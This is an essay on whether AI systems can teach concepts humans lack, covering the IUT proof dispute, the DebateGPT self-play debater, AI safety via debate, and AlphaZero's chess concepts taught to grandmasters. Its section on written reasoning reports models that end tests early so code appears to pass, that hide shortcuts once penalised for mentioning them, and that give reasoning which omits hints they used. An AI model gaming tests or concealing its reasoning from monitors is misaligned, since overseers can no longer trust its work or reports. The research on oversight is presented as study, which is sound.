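A reader who lacks a concept has much the same experience as one who has found a gap in a proof, because both reach a line and cannot see why it follows. The author can tell them to study harder, and they can reply that there is nothing more to learn.

Knowing IUT better than anyone doesn't make Mochizuki a good judge of what his readers are missing. A person who has worked with an idea for many years can fill in a missing step without noticing, or forget that a distinction was ever hard to see. Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, holds that the logic of the supposedly difficult part is very simple. He describes a vicious cycle in which outsiders won't study the papers until they see a clear synopsis, while experts say nobody can properly understand the logic without studying the papers. IUT depends on the idea of an algorithm that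 builds one kind of mathematical object from another, and he suggests that many readers are unfamiliar with this idea.

Project LANA has a different complaint. It wants a proof that two matchings are equal. The two sides also disagree on whether an explanation has succeeded. After the last bootcamp, Mochizuki's group wrote outline Lean code for the disputed step. In April 2026 he reported that the code recorded the logic in a form nobody could deny, though it needed more detail before release. The LANA team welcomed the code but found that it still assumed many parts without proof, and in July they considered the obstacle unresolved.

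Hoshi was more willing to doubt the explanation. In March 2026 he said that he had not fully done his job, since many members still felt there was a wall. But if the proof had a gap, members would still feel that wall even with an excellent teacher.

### Telling a gap from a missing concept

A complete Lean proof of Corollary 3.12 would show that the step is sound, even to people who still found it baffling. But only mathematicians can decide whether the formal definitions capture what the theory means, as Adam Topaz, one of the Lean experts on the team, points out. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) adds that when an AI has written the code, readers need to run some tests before they rely on it.

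The absence of a Lean proof is weaker evidence, since people may not have finished writing it. But in December 2020 Scholze challenged Lean users to check a difficult theorem from his own new theory, and a team led by Topaz and Johan Commelin finished in a year and a half. Topaz and Commelin have now spent about as long on one step of IUT. This counts against Mochizuki's proof but doesn't refute it, because they started with less understanding of the subject and IUT relies on a great deal of earlier work that nobody has put into Lean.

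Independent use is another sign that a concept is sound. Scholze introduced "perfectoid spaces" at about the time Mochizuki posted his papers. They were also new and hard, but mathematicians elsewhere soon used them, and in 2016 Yves André used them to prove a conjecture in algebra that was more than forty years old. IUT has capable defenders, but most of those who use it learned it from Mochizuki or his colleagues. Outsiders who have studied it tend to report trouble at the same point in the proof. *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)* reports that James Douglas Boyd spent a long time with Mochizuki's group and then wrote a summary that treats the Scholze–Stix objection as a significant problem.

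Outsiders could also judge the theory by results they can check themselves. In 2022 Mochizuki and four colleagues published numerical versions of his inequalities and used them to prove Fermat's last theorem for very large prime exponents. But Wiles had proved the whole theorem in the 1990s, so the agreement is little evidence for the theory. Testing the abc conjecture on more triples wouldn't help much either, because nearly everyone expects it to hold whether or not Mochizuki has proved it. A useful test would be to confirm a surprising consequence of IUT without using the theory.

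The conjecture may soon be settled another way. On 7 December 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and a colleague had proved it, along with several other famous problems in number theory, by working with the company's AI model Claude. According to Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026), he said that the key was to find "the right definition", after which everything was ready. By the next day he had released the statements in Lean, with the placeholder "sorry" in place of each proof. Once the proofs are out, Lean can check them, as it has checked other proofs found with AI this year. A checked proof would show that Mochizuki's conclusion is true, but not that Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11.

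## A debating machine that would explain itself by its own history

Mathematicians rarely keep a complete record of the doubts and false starts behind a theory, but a machine that reaches its answers by arguing with itself could. Bricman and colleagues, whose prototype was called DebateGPT, wanted to use such a record for teaching.

The team first needed a way to tell who is winning a debate. In a formal proof, anyone can check each step against agreed rules, but people who argue in ordinary language often share no axioms. They considered counting a position as sound if no opponent can undermine it. An opponent could then win just by contradicting everything, so the team also wanted the opponent's own statements to fit together.

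### Ranking statements like web pages

The scoring method, ArgRank, treats every statement in a debate as a point in a network, with an arrow from each statement to every other. Each arrow has a weight between 0 and 1. A weight near 1 means the first statement supports the second, a weight near 0 means it contradicts it, and 0.5 is neutral. A small language model assigns the weights. It learned from hundreds of thousands of sentence pairs that people had labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither.

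ArgRank then applies PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages. All the statements start with equal "authority". The computer repeatedly redistributes each statement's authority among the others, in proportion to the weights of its arrows, until the values settle. A statement scores highly if other high-scoring statements support it. Each party's score is the average for its statements, scaled so that all the parties' scores add up to 1.

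Suppose Ann and Bob make two statements each. Ann's support each other, with weights of 0.9. Bob's contradict each other, and Ann's and Bob's contradict one another, all with weights of 0.1. Each of Ann's statements passes 0.9/1.1, or 82%, of its authority to her other statement. Each of Bob's gives equal shares to the other three, so two-thirds of his authority goes to Ann. Her total rises from 50% to 74%, then to 78%, and settles at 79%. Bob loses because his statements don't support each other. (PageRank normally also gives every point a small fixed share, which would narrow the gap a little.)

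Oddly, the scores would have been exactly the same if Bob's statements had supported all the others with weights of 0.9 instead of contradicting them, because PageRank uses only the relative weights of the arrows that leave a statement.

### Learning to win

DebateGPT was a single language model that played every party in a debate, a method known as self-play. The numbers of parties, rounds and neutral "facts" varied at random. The facts stood in for observations of the world. Some parties also gained or lost from another party's score, so helping an ally sometimes raised a party's own score.

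After ArgRank scored a batch of debates, the training algorithm adjusted the model to make winning utterances more likely and losing ones less likely. The team then threw the debates away, generated new ones with the adjusted model and repeated the process.

The model's opponents should improve along with it. In the first batch, a few utterances will happen to be better argued than the rest. Training teaches the model to argue that well routinely, so utterances in the next batch must be even better to win. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, improved in much the same way by playing against itself.

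Bricman and colleagues compare the resulting model to a lawyer. It learns to make the best case for whichever party it is playing, whether or not that party is right. They hoped that truth would come out of a contest between equally skilled advocates.

### Is a claim true if nothing can be said against it?

That hope rests on a working test of truth, under which a claim is true if and only if there is no coherent challenge to it. If someone says that the keys are on the ledge, the only coherent challenge is that they are not there, so looking for a challenge is the same as checking the claim.

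The test combines two statements. One is that a true claim has no coherent challenge, which Bricman and colleagues think only spells out what a challenge is. But true claims often face coherent challenges. Priestley's experiment with charcoal and iron scale was one to Lavoisier, and it stood until Cruickshank identified the gas. The test therefore has to mean challenges that nobody could ever defeat, since a true claim can't have any of those.

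The other statement is that a claim with no coherent challenge is true. The paper shows that this is much stronger. If it holds, every false claim P has a coherent challenge. That challenge is a reason to accept "not P", which is true because P is false. If that reason has survived an exhaustive search for challenges to it, it is a sufficient reason. If we call "not P" Q, the statement becomes "If Q is true, there is a sufficient reason to accept Q."

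This is very close to the principle of sufficient reason, the principle that every fact has an explanation. Gottfried Leibniz, who named it in the late seventeenth century, thought it supported the existence of God, since the world as a whole would need an explanation too. Some philosophers argue that it implies that nothing could have been different.

The principle that every truth has a sufficient reason is hard to prove or refute by debate. Failing to find a challenge to it proves it only if we already accept that unchallenged claims are true. To refute it, a critic must convince us of a truth that has no sufficient reason, but in doing so the critic has probably given us a reason. Bricman and colleagues mention free choices and random quantum events as possible exceptions.

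They don't think we are in a position to doubt the principle. In five psychological studies, people consistently judged that facts must have explanations, even facts that nobody could ever explain. The philosopher Michael Della Rocca asks anyone who believes that only some facts have explanations to say what separates those facts from the rest. These are reasons to think the principle is hard to give up. But the studies show what people expect of the world, and those expectations may be wrong.

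The derivation also conflates reasons to accept a claim with reasons why the claim is true. A falling barometer is a good reason to accept that a storm is coming, but it doesn't explain the storm. The steps above support only the conclusion that there is a sufficient reason to accept each truth. A machine could give users such a reason, which would let them check its answer, without explaining why the answer is true.

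Even the weaker version has exceptions if evidence can disappear. An oak had either an odd or an even number of leaves on a given morning a thousand years ago. If no trace is left, nobody can coherently challenge "odd" or "even", and the test counts both as true. Bricman and colleagues partly allow for this by saying that the debaters need access to whatever they are debating. They add that a debate might never end, and that a machine with unlimited computing power could invent a whole consistent world around a false claim.

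### What the prototype did

Bricman and colleagues announced the work in July 2023, and the results are weak evidence of what current models could do. To test ArgRank, they used ChatGPT to help write 35 debates of about five rounds each. Three members of the team judged the debates, and the majority decided each winner. ArgRank picked the same winner in 19 of the 35 debates, or 54%. Tossing a coin would match about 17 or 18.

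An older method from the study of formal argument agreed with the judges 80% of the time. But a person had to put each debate into formal notation and decide which considerations outweighed which, such as whether to trust the BBC's weather forecast over CNN's. Those decisions are a large part of a judge's work, so the comparison makes the older method look better than it is.

The team traced some of the trouble to the models that supply the weights. They collected a hundred examples each of a valid argument and a common fallacy. In one valid example, a dog barks whenever it detects an intruder, and it isn't barking, so it hasn't detected one. The fallacy starts from the same rule but argues that if the dog hasn't detected an intruder, it isn't barking, although dogs also bark for other reasons.

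Given one valid and one fallacious argument, the smallest model scored the valid one higher about 70% of the time. The largest model, nearly fourteen times the size, did no better than chance. When the team moved the "nots" to make valid arguments about dogs that bark only when there is no intruder, every model performed at chance. The models seemed to be scoring whether a sentence fitted what people usually say about dogs.

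DebateGPT won 38 of 64 debates (59%) against the version of the model from before the training. A fair coin tossed 64 times would come up heads at least that often about one time in twelve. If ArgRank picked the winners, as it did during training, the result shows at most that the model had become better at winning by ArgRank's scoring. Size seemed to matter more, since in a tournament among four sizes of GPT-2, an older family of language models, the ratings implied that the largest would beat the smallest 94% of the time.

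Bricman later called the results poor and planned to replace ArgRank with established methods of scoring arguments. Newer language models may be able to do some of the judging directly. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) tested four models by having them rank the arguments in debates from the text alone, then compared their rankings with those of a formal method that used the whole network of which arguments supported or attacked which. All four did significantly better when the prompt included worked examples and asked them to reason step by step. Debate length also seemed to affect how well they did.

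### The history as a lesson

Bricman and colleagues think that a far better version of DebateGPT might give answers in concepts its users lack. They suggest that the program should then "present its own debating history as a process of discovery". The challenges that led to the answer may contain what a person needs to understand it. They say Descartes did roughly this in the *Meditations*. Lakatos's lesson on Euler's formula has the same form.

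The proposal takes up only a few sentences, and the team reported no experiment in which anyone tried to learn something from a DebateGPT debate. Their training procedure discarded the debates after each update, so the prototype would have had little history to present.

The debates are easy to store but would take a long time to read. Suppose a machine settles a question after 10,000 debates, each with two parties, six rounds and thirty words per turn. The transcript would have 3.6 million words, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need 240 hours to read it. Much of it would be repetition. The debates could even form a cycle, in which one position beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first. Bricman and colleagues discuss such cycles as a problem for training, but they would also be a problem for a pupil, who could follow every step and return to the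 position they started from.

A machine could pick out the turning points, as Lakatos did. This selection is harmless if the user only wants to understand the answer. But a user may also want the history as evidence that the machine reached its answer in a sensible way. A tidied version is much less useful for that, because it may replace the step that decided the matter with one that people find more convincing.

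A deeper difficulty is that the debates may use the crucial concept without ever introducing it. Self-play also changes the model between debates, and thousands of small adjustments, none of which anybody argued for, could lead it to group cases in a new way. Both sides in later debates would already rely on the new grouping, because the same model plays both. Lakatos's pupils start with cubes and counting, which readers already understand, but a person who opened the machine's record at the debate that settled the question might find the unfamiliar concept in the first line.

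Bricman and colleagues suggest keeping some older versions of the model so that the newest version can still beat simpler opponents. A teacher could also use them to help people understand the newest version, starting with debates from a version that still argued in familiar terms and moving forward from there. Nobody knows whether the changes from one version to the next would be small enough for a person to follow.

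### What goes without saying

Debaters also leave a lot unsaid. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out that "All Fred's children are asleep, and Fred has children" sounds odd, because anyone who says the first half has already assumed the second. Listeners normally accept such assumptions without comment. Two copies of one model share far more assumptions than two people do, so they might never state an assumption that a human reader lacks.

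Bricman and colleagues would prefer debates in which the parties state everything. They doubt this is possible, because there is no clear line between the assumptions that matter and the rest. Stating everything would also make the record much longer.

ArgRank has unstated assumptions of its own. In one of the labelled sentence pairs behind it, a description of a girl making a snow angel counts as supporting "A girl outside plays in the snow." The inference is fine if you know that people make snow angels outdoors. The weights contain thousands of human assumptions like this, and debaters can't challenge them because they aren't statements in the debate.

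This limits how far past human concepts the machine could go. A model trained on human sentences has no basis for scoring one statement as support for another if no human writing implies a connection between them. A scorer trained on the chemistry of 1770 would probably have given "Metals are elements" a low score, and self-play would then have trained the debater to avoid it.

The team considered two remedies. One is to settle each weight by another debate, about whether the first statement supports the second. But that debate needs weights too, and so does every debate after it, until the human-trained model supplies the weights. The other remedy adapts a technique by Collin Burns and colleagues, who estimated whether a language model internally treats a statement as true, without relying on what it writes. They gave the model the statement twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No",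 and looked for a pattern in its internal activity that gave the two versions probabilities adding up to 1. Bricman and colleagues hoped that a similar method could measure whether two statements fit together.

Either remedy would have a drawback. A scorer that rewards only what makes sense in human terms also keeps the debates understandable to people. Without it, the machine could develop new concepts more freely, but nothing in the training would favour arguments that people can follow.

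### A lawyer as a teacher

DebateGPT's training rewarded winning, and a good advocate can convince an audience without teaching it anything. A user who has watched the machine defeat forty objections in a row may therefore feel that the matter is clear without understanding it. A better test of understanding than that feeling would be to stop the replay after a challenge and ask the user to work out the reply.

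Bricman and colleagues wanted the machine to teach, but they didn't train it to. A teacher succeeds when the pupil can do something new, and a score for winning debates doesn't measure this. Developers could also reward explanations that people rate as clear, but experience with today's models suggests that this could damage the record.

### Written reasoning in current models

Many language models now write out a "chain of thought" before they answer. The text describes trying an approach, finding a problem with it and trying another, so it looks like the kind of history that a retracing machine would present.

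A model's written reasoning isn't always readable. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, a model it had trained only by rewarding correct results, produced reasoning that mixed languages and was hard to read. When training its next model, the company added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. Later that year Arun Jose examined 14 reasoning models and found that most of them, apart from Anthropic's Claude models, sometimes produced reasoning that neither people nor other models could follow, before giving a clear final answer. The reasoning became less readable on harder questions, where people would most need to follow it.

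In Jose's tests, accuracy fell by 53% when a model had to answer using only the readable parts of its reasoning, which suggests that the garbled parts helped it answer. But when Jose had models answer the same question many times, the readable attempts were as accurate as the garbled ones. The garbled text might be a private shorthand, or partly a harmless by-product of training.

Readable reasoning may still be unfaithful, meaning it doesn't report what led to the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers slipped hints about the answer into test questions. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did 39%. In many of the other cases, the model wrote an elaborate argument for the hinted answer,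 even when the hint was wrong. Training the model to make more use of its reasoning on hard problems helped at first, but the share of faithful reasoning levelled off below 30%.

A pupil who studied one of those arguments would learn a way of reaching the answer that the model had not used. If the hint was wrong, the argument would also contain a mistake, which the pupil would have to find without help.

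Written reasoning is still useful for catching cheating. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) describes research at OpenAI on a model that sometimes ended software tests early to make its program appear to pass. A monitor given only the model's actions caught 60% of these cases, and one also given its reasoning caught 95%. When the researchers penalised a model for mentioning such tricks in its reasoning, it stopped mentioning them but kept using them, though less often.

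Google had a similar experience by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of its shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the same run.

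If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were about 46 unmentioned shortcuts at the end for every 11 at the start. The penalty is the likely cause, because in a comparable run where it could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The run was small and was not used for any released model, so the exact percentages may not hold in larger runs. Google cites it as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

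The same thing could happen to a machine that explains itself by its history. If people reward it for histories they find clear and reasonable, it may learn to write such histories regardless of what happened. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, was already unusually good at controlling what appears in its reasoning. A developer could try to avoid this problem by leaving the original record alone and training a separate model to explain it. Users would then have to trust the second model, though they could compare its account with the original.

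### Debate in front of a person

Bricman and colleagues left people out of the judging. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had proposed debates in which two copies of an AI system argue for opposite answers and a person decides which one won. They hoped that a person could judge correctly even when the question was far too hard for that person to answer alone.

Chess shows how this might work. One debater claims that White can win a certain position in 549 moves, and the other denies it. They play the game out, and the judge sees White deliver checkmate. The judge has seen only one of an enormous number of possible games, but if Black defended as well as anyone could, that game is good evidence that White can win against any other defence. Irving and his co-authors proved more generally that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can do only a modest amount of checking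 can settle problems whose full solution may take exponentially more steps.

The judge in the chess example still doesn't know why White wins. This kind of debate is a way to check an answer, but it may not explain the answer to the judge.

Experiments with simpler questions have gone well. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that language-model judges became more accurate when the debaters had been trained to win. Training a single model to persuade a judge without an opponent brought no such benefit. This supports one of the ideas behind DebateGPT, that advocates are more useful in pairs. But the judges in both experiments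 already had all the concepts they needed to understand the text they could not read.

A critic of the method has described a judge who lacks a concept. In the example, an inventor shows the judge, a manager, a box that supposedly produces electricity forever. An employee objects that perpetual motion is impossible, but the manager has never heard of conservation of energy. The inventor plugs something into the box and it runs, which the manager finds very convincing.

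Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the employee can break the objection into parts: energy cannot be created, electricity is a form of energy, the box contains no endless source of it, and together these rule out the inventor's claim. The inventor has to dispute at least one part. The debaters then break down that part alone, and continue until they reach something the manager can check, such as the result of an experiment. The manager never needs to understand the undisputed parts. Shah regards letting people oversee claims they don't understand as a main purpose of debate.

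The critic then asked what happens if the manager wants to know what energy is and nobody can explain it. Shah accepted that debate with no upper limit on the debaters' ability depends on the universality thesis, the claim that people can understand anything that can be understood. But he did not expect the gap between judge and debaters to be so wide that the judge could never grasp the debaters' concepts, even with unlimited time and explanation. He would also keep the gap fairly small at each step by using systems people have already checked to help oversee slightly more capable ones.

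The critic answered that differences between people are already large enough to cause this problem, and that a model's abilities may jump even when its developers increase its size gradually. Another participant suggested weakening a strong model by adding measured amounts of noise to its internal activity, which would give as many intermediate levels of ability as anyone wanted. The critic thought the noise might not remove the jumps. Nobody in the exchange had measurements of how wide a gap a judge can manage.

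Small steps could also work for oversight without giving people understanding. After several steps, machines do most of the detailed judging. Each machine may understand the one just above it, while the people at the start of the chain understand only the first few machines.

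## AlphaZero's chess ideas, taught to four grandmasters

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with only the rules of chess, learned by competing against itself, as DebateGPT did, and soon played better than any human. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Google DeepMind and Oxford searched it for ideas that people lack and then tested whether four grandmasters could learn them. Their longer 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, has more of the puzzles and the players' comments.

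### Two overlapping circles

Schut and colleagues draw two overlapping circles, H for the concepts and knowledge that humans have and M for those that the machine has. They look for what is in M but not in H.

In a talk, *Alignment and Interpretability* (Kim, 2023), team member Been Kim explains the picture with the Korean word *jeong*, a feeling somewhere between liking and love that is never romantic and takes time to grow. English speakers can learn the concept, but they first need to hear a good deal about Korean culture. Kim expects the gap between people and machines to be wider, since they don't share even basic things like having families.

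People and AlphaZero share some chess concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered from AlphaZero's internal activity, although it was trained without human games.

In this picture, learning means adding an item to H, which fits chess better than it fits the change from phlogiston to oxygen.

### Finding a direction

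The team defines a concept as a "unit of knowledge". It must be useful for some task, contain nothing irrelevant, and be something one player can pass on to another.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network suggests moves and estimates who will win. The search follows the suggestions several moves ahead and picks the line that turns out best. For each position, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers. The team looked for new concepts in two layers, one of which produces 16,384 numbers.

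The team assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, meaning a list of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

Suppose a layer had only three numbers. A position in the line AlphaZero chose gives (0.2, 0.9, 0.4), and one in a line it rejected gives (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The weights (0, 1, 0) score the first position at 0.9 and the second at 0.3, so they separate the two. The real method compares the chosen line with several rejected ones, move by move. If v is the list of weights, and z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's numbers at step t of a chosen and a rejected line, the problem is:

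minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step t

The first term is the total size of the weights. Keeping it small tends to leave most of them at zero, which is how the team removes irrelevant material. A list of all zeros also satisfies the conditions as written, so a working program needs an extra rule to exclude it. For plans that aim to prevent something, the team reverses the inequality. This is a convex optimisation problem, so standard software can reliably find the best solution.

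The team first tried the method on concepts people already have. The directions it found for the presence of a particular piece, such as a rook, correctly ordered 99% of new pairs of positions. Those for themes from a set of strategy puzzles correctly ordered 92%.

To look for new concepts, the researchers used positions on which the final AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version disagreed about the best move. Each position gives at most a few dozen conditions for choosing a direction's 16,384 weights, so many directions will fit by accident. The researchers therefore had to discard most of the directions they found.

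### Two filters

The first filter tests whether a concept can be taught. The team collected other positions in which the same direction separated AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one. As the student, they used an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student to imitate the final version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest.

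For comparison, the researchers trained another student on positions drawn at random from AlphaZero's games. The students that had studied a concept did better than this one on new examples of the concept. They also did better on random positions, though by less, so part of the benefit may be that the concept positions are good training material in general. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

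This test of a concept resembles asking Kirwan what Lavoisier's theory implied about a new experiment, since the student network has to handle cases it has not seen. But the student is an earlier version of its teacher, so an idea that the student learns easily may be very hard for a person.

The second filter tests for novelty. The team fed the network 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and as many from AlphaZero's. In the layer of 16,384 numbers, the patterns from the human positions varied in 7,857 independent directions, and those from AlphaZero's positions varied in 8,269. The team then tried to rebuild each concept from the main directions in each set, and kept a concept only if AlphaZero's set always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of every thousand candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

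The novelty filter measures which positions come up in people's games, but the team wanted to know what people understand. A grandmaster may know an idea well but rarely get to use it because opponents prevent it. The candidates also came from AlphaZero's games, which probably helps them match AlphaZero's set.

### The queen turns back

In one of the positions that passed, White's queen and rooks are close to Black's exposed king. Most players would capture on h5 with a rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead moves the queen to c1, on White's back row.

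White has no way to break through, although the attack looks promising. From c1 the queen can go to c4, on the other side of the board, where a rook, a bishop and a pawn can join it. If Black replies with queen to e5, for example, White plays queen to c4, exchanges a knight for a bishop, and takes on c6. The plan is slow and gives Black time to regroup, but according to AlphaZero's calculations nothing else keeps White's advantage. The grandmaster who studied this position took with the rook and thought this was White's only way to equalise.

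Schut and colleagues describe the underlying concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board. They warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

### Five hours of chess

The four grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Dommaraju Gukesh, who went on to win the world championship in 2024. Each had two hours at home to solve 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each concept, and write down their moves and thoughts. They then spent an hour going through the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred line and some alternatives. Finally, they had two hours to solve new puzzles on the same concepts.

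The team didn't tell the grandmasters which puzzles belonged together, and randomly assigned puzzles to the first and last sets. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move and the player's comments didn't give the wrong reasons for it. All four improved, though the team published their scores without names.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
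| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles on one concept and two of the last four. In one of the first four, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn move leaves Black's king less protected. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever".

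In another puzzle on this concept, AlphaZero prepares to push a pawn that shelters its own king. The same grandmaster understood the plan but said it was "not natural".

Other comments show the players disagreeing with AlphaZero or failing to learn from it. In one drawn position, AlphaZero made a move that forced the draw at once. The grandmaster objected that this was in practice the worst of the drawing moves, because Black could have played on without risk and waited for a human opponent to make a mistake. AlphaZero had trained only against itself, so it had not been trained to set problems for weaker players. On a concept about gaining space instead of winning back a pawn, one player found the right move before the lesson but missed a similar one afterwards, rejecting it because of a rook move that AlphaZero rated as a mistake.

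### What else could explain the improvement?

Schut and colleagues describe no control group, such as players who solved both sets of puzzles without studying AlphaZero's moves in between, or who studied its moves in unrelated positions. The grandmasters may simply have noticed that the answers tended to be quiet and surprising, and looked for similar moves in the last set. The team mentions this possibility but thinks grandmasters are less prone to it because they look for hidden ideas anyway.

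The study could have included a simple check: puzzles on concepts that a player had not studied. If the player had improved on those as well, the lesson would have taught something more general than the concepts. The team made this kind of comparison for the student networks but not for the grandmasters.

The study was also small. Only one grandmaster studied each of the 13 concepts, attempting about four puzzles on it beforehand and about four afterwards. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The study reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Scores change by whole numbers, so with eight gains, two losses and an average of 0.85, the standard error must be at least 0.32. That puts the average at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, compared with the seven implied by the published figure.

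Kim says that coaches can spend weeks or months teaching players of this class one new thing, and finds it remarkable that the four grandmasters changed so much. They studied each concept for about 15 or 20 minutes. Their improvement in so little time could mean that AlphaZero's examples are unusually good, but it also makes it more likely that they partly learned a general habit of looking for such moves.

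The scores could also understate what the grandmasters learned. In the last round they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. They may have understood the idea but trusted their old habits more. Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and say a larger study is needed. DeepMind has not released AlphaZero or its games, so outsiders cannot repeat the search for concepts, but they can use the published puzzles.

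### New concepts, or old ones against habit?

Grandmasters already know every step in these plans, such as moving a queen to the other side of the board, provoking a weakness or sacrificing material for a long-term advantage. One of them wanted to sacrifice a bishop in a position where AlphaZero chose a quiet pawn move. After seeing AlphaZero's choice, the grandmaster called the sacrifice "too emotional" and the pawn move strong but still within a human way of seeing chess.

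Schut and colleagues largely accept this. They count new ways of using existing knowledge as part of M outside H, and say the concepts often combine known ideas in ways that break the usual rules. Chess teachers tell beginners to control the centre, bring out their pieces and get the king to safety. AlphaZero was trained without these principles, and the team suspects it differs from people mainly in which ideas it treats as relevant to a position.

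A concept can be new even if its parts are familiar. A simple polyhedron has ordinary faces and edges, but the concept was new to Lakatos's pupils because it grouped solids in a way that explained where Euler's formula holds. By that standard, AlphaZero's concepts are new if they group positions that players would not have put together and if the grouping helps players choose a move. The grandmasters' scores are weak evidence that the grouping helps, but nobody tested whether players would have made it themselves. Researchers could ask players to sort a mixed set of positions after the lesson. Even Schut and colleagues find it hard to say exactly what the puzzles with the bishop and the king's pawn have in common.

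Even if the concepts are new, they are much easier to approach than Lavoisier's chemistry was for Priestley. The players could follow AlphaZero's lines immediately in ordinary chess notation, and they did not have to give up any belief they needed for the rest of the game. The study shows at most that people can learn new concepts this close to the ones they already have.

### Learning without words

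The team gave the grandmasters no verbal explanation. Kim says this avoided the failures of existing explanation methods, some of which produce much the same output for a trained network as for one with random settings. It also meant the team didn't have to find words for concepts that may have none. But the players had to work out for themselves what the examples had in common. Physics students do something similar with Kuhn's model problems, though a teacher normally tells them which problems are alike, such as the pendulum and the falling stone.

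The examples included some of the lines AlphaZero had rejected, so the players could see part of the case against other moves. This is a little like retracing, but the rejected lines came from AlphaZero and often weren't the ones a player had wanted to try. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players enter their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies. A grandmaster who wanted to take with the rook could then find out why the attack fails.

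### Move 37

Professional Go players have had this kind of help for years, but they had none when a machine first surprised them. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone much further from the edge than was traditional. AlphaGo had learned partly from human games, so it could estimate how likely a person was to make the same move. It put the chance at 1 in 10,000, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022). AlphaGo won the game and the match.

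Schut and colleagues use the move as their main example of something only a machine knew. Kim says that players can perhaps explain it in hindsight, with pages of analysis, but still don't quite know how to generalise it. A single brilliant move fits many different concepts. A year later Ke Jie, then the world's top player, lost 3–0 to a newer AlphaGo. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (Gobet and Sala, 2019) quotes his conclusion that "computers tell us that humans are completely wrong".

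The quality of professional Go play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, using 5.8 million moves from the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's own choice.

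Players also left known sequences of moves earlier. Before AlphaGo, the move that departed from a known sequence lowered a player's chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points more than other moves did. Afterwards, the difference was about 0.1 points.

To test whether the players had just memorised the programs' moves, Shin and colleagues removed every move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total. The remaining moves had improved too. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, although 99% of games had left all known sequences by move 21. So had replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's choice. Memory alone can't easily explain these improvements. The professionals had learned something they could use in new positions, but we can't tell from these figures whether it was new concepts or better judgement in using the old ones.

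The timing suggests that Go players improved because they could test their own ideas with AI programs. In *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) studied 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals and found that seeing AlphaGo's games brought no meaningful improvement. Play improved after October 2017, when free programs such as Leela Zero became available. These programs show the winning chances for each possible move and how the program would answer it. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that also supports this explanation, in which Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to such a program, did not improve significantly while their peers did.

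This is some evidence that the interactive lessons Schut and colleagues propose would teach people more than a machine's moves alone. But the free programs also gave players unlimited practice material, including analysis of their own games, whereas only a limited number of AlphaGo's games were available to study. More practice could explain some of the difference.

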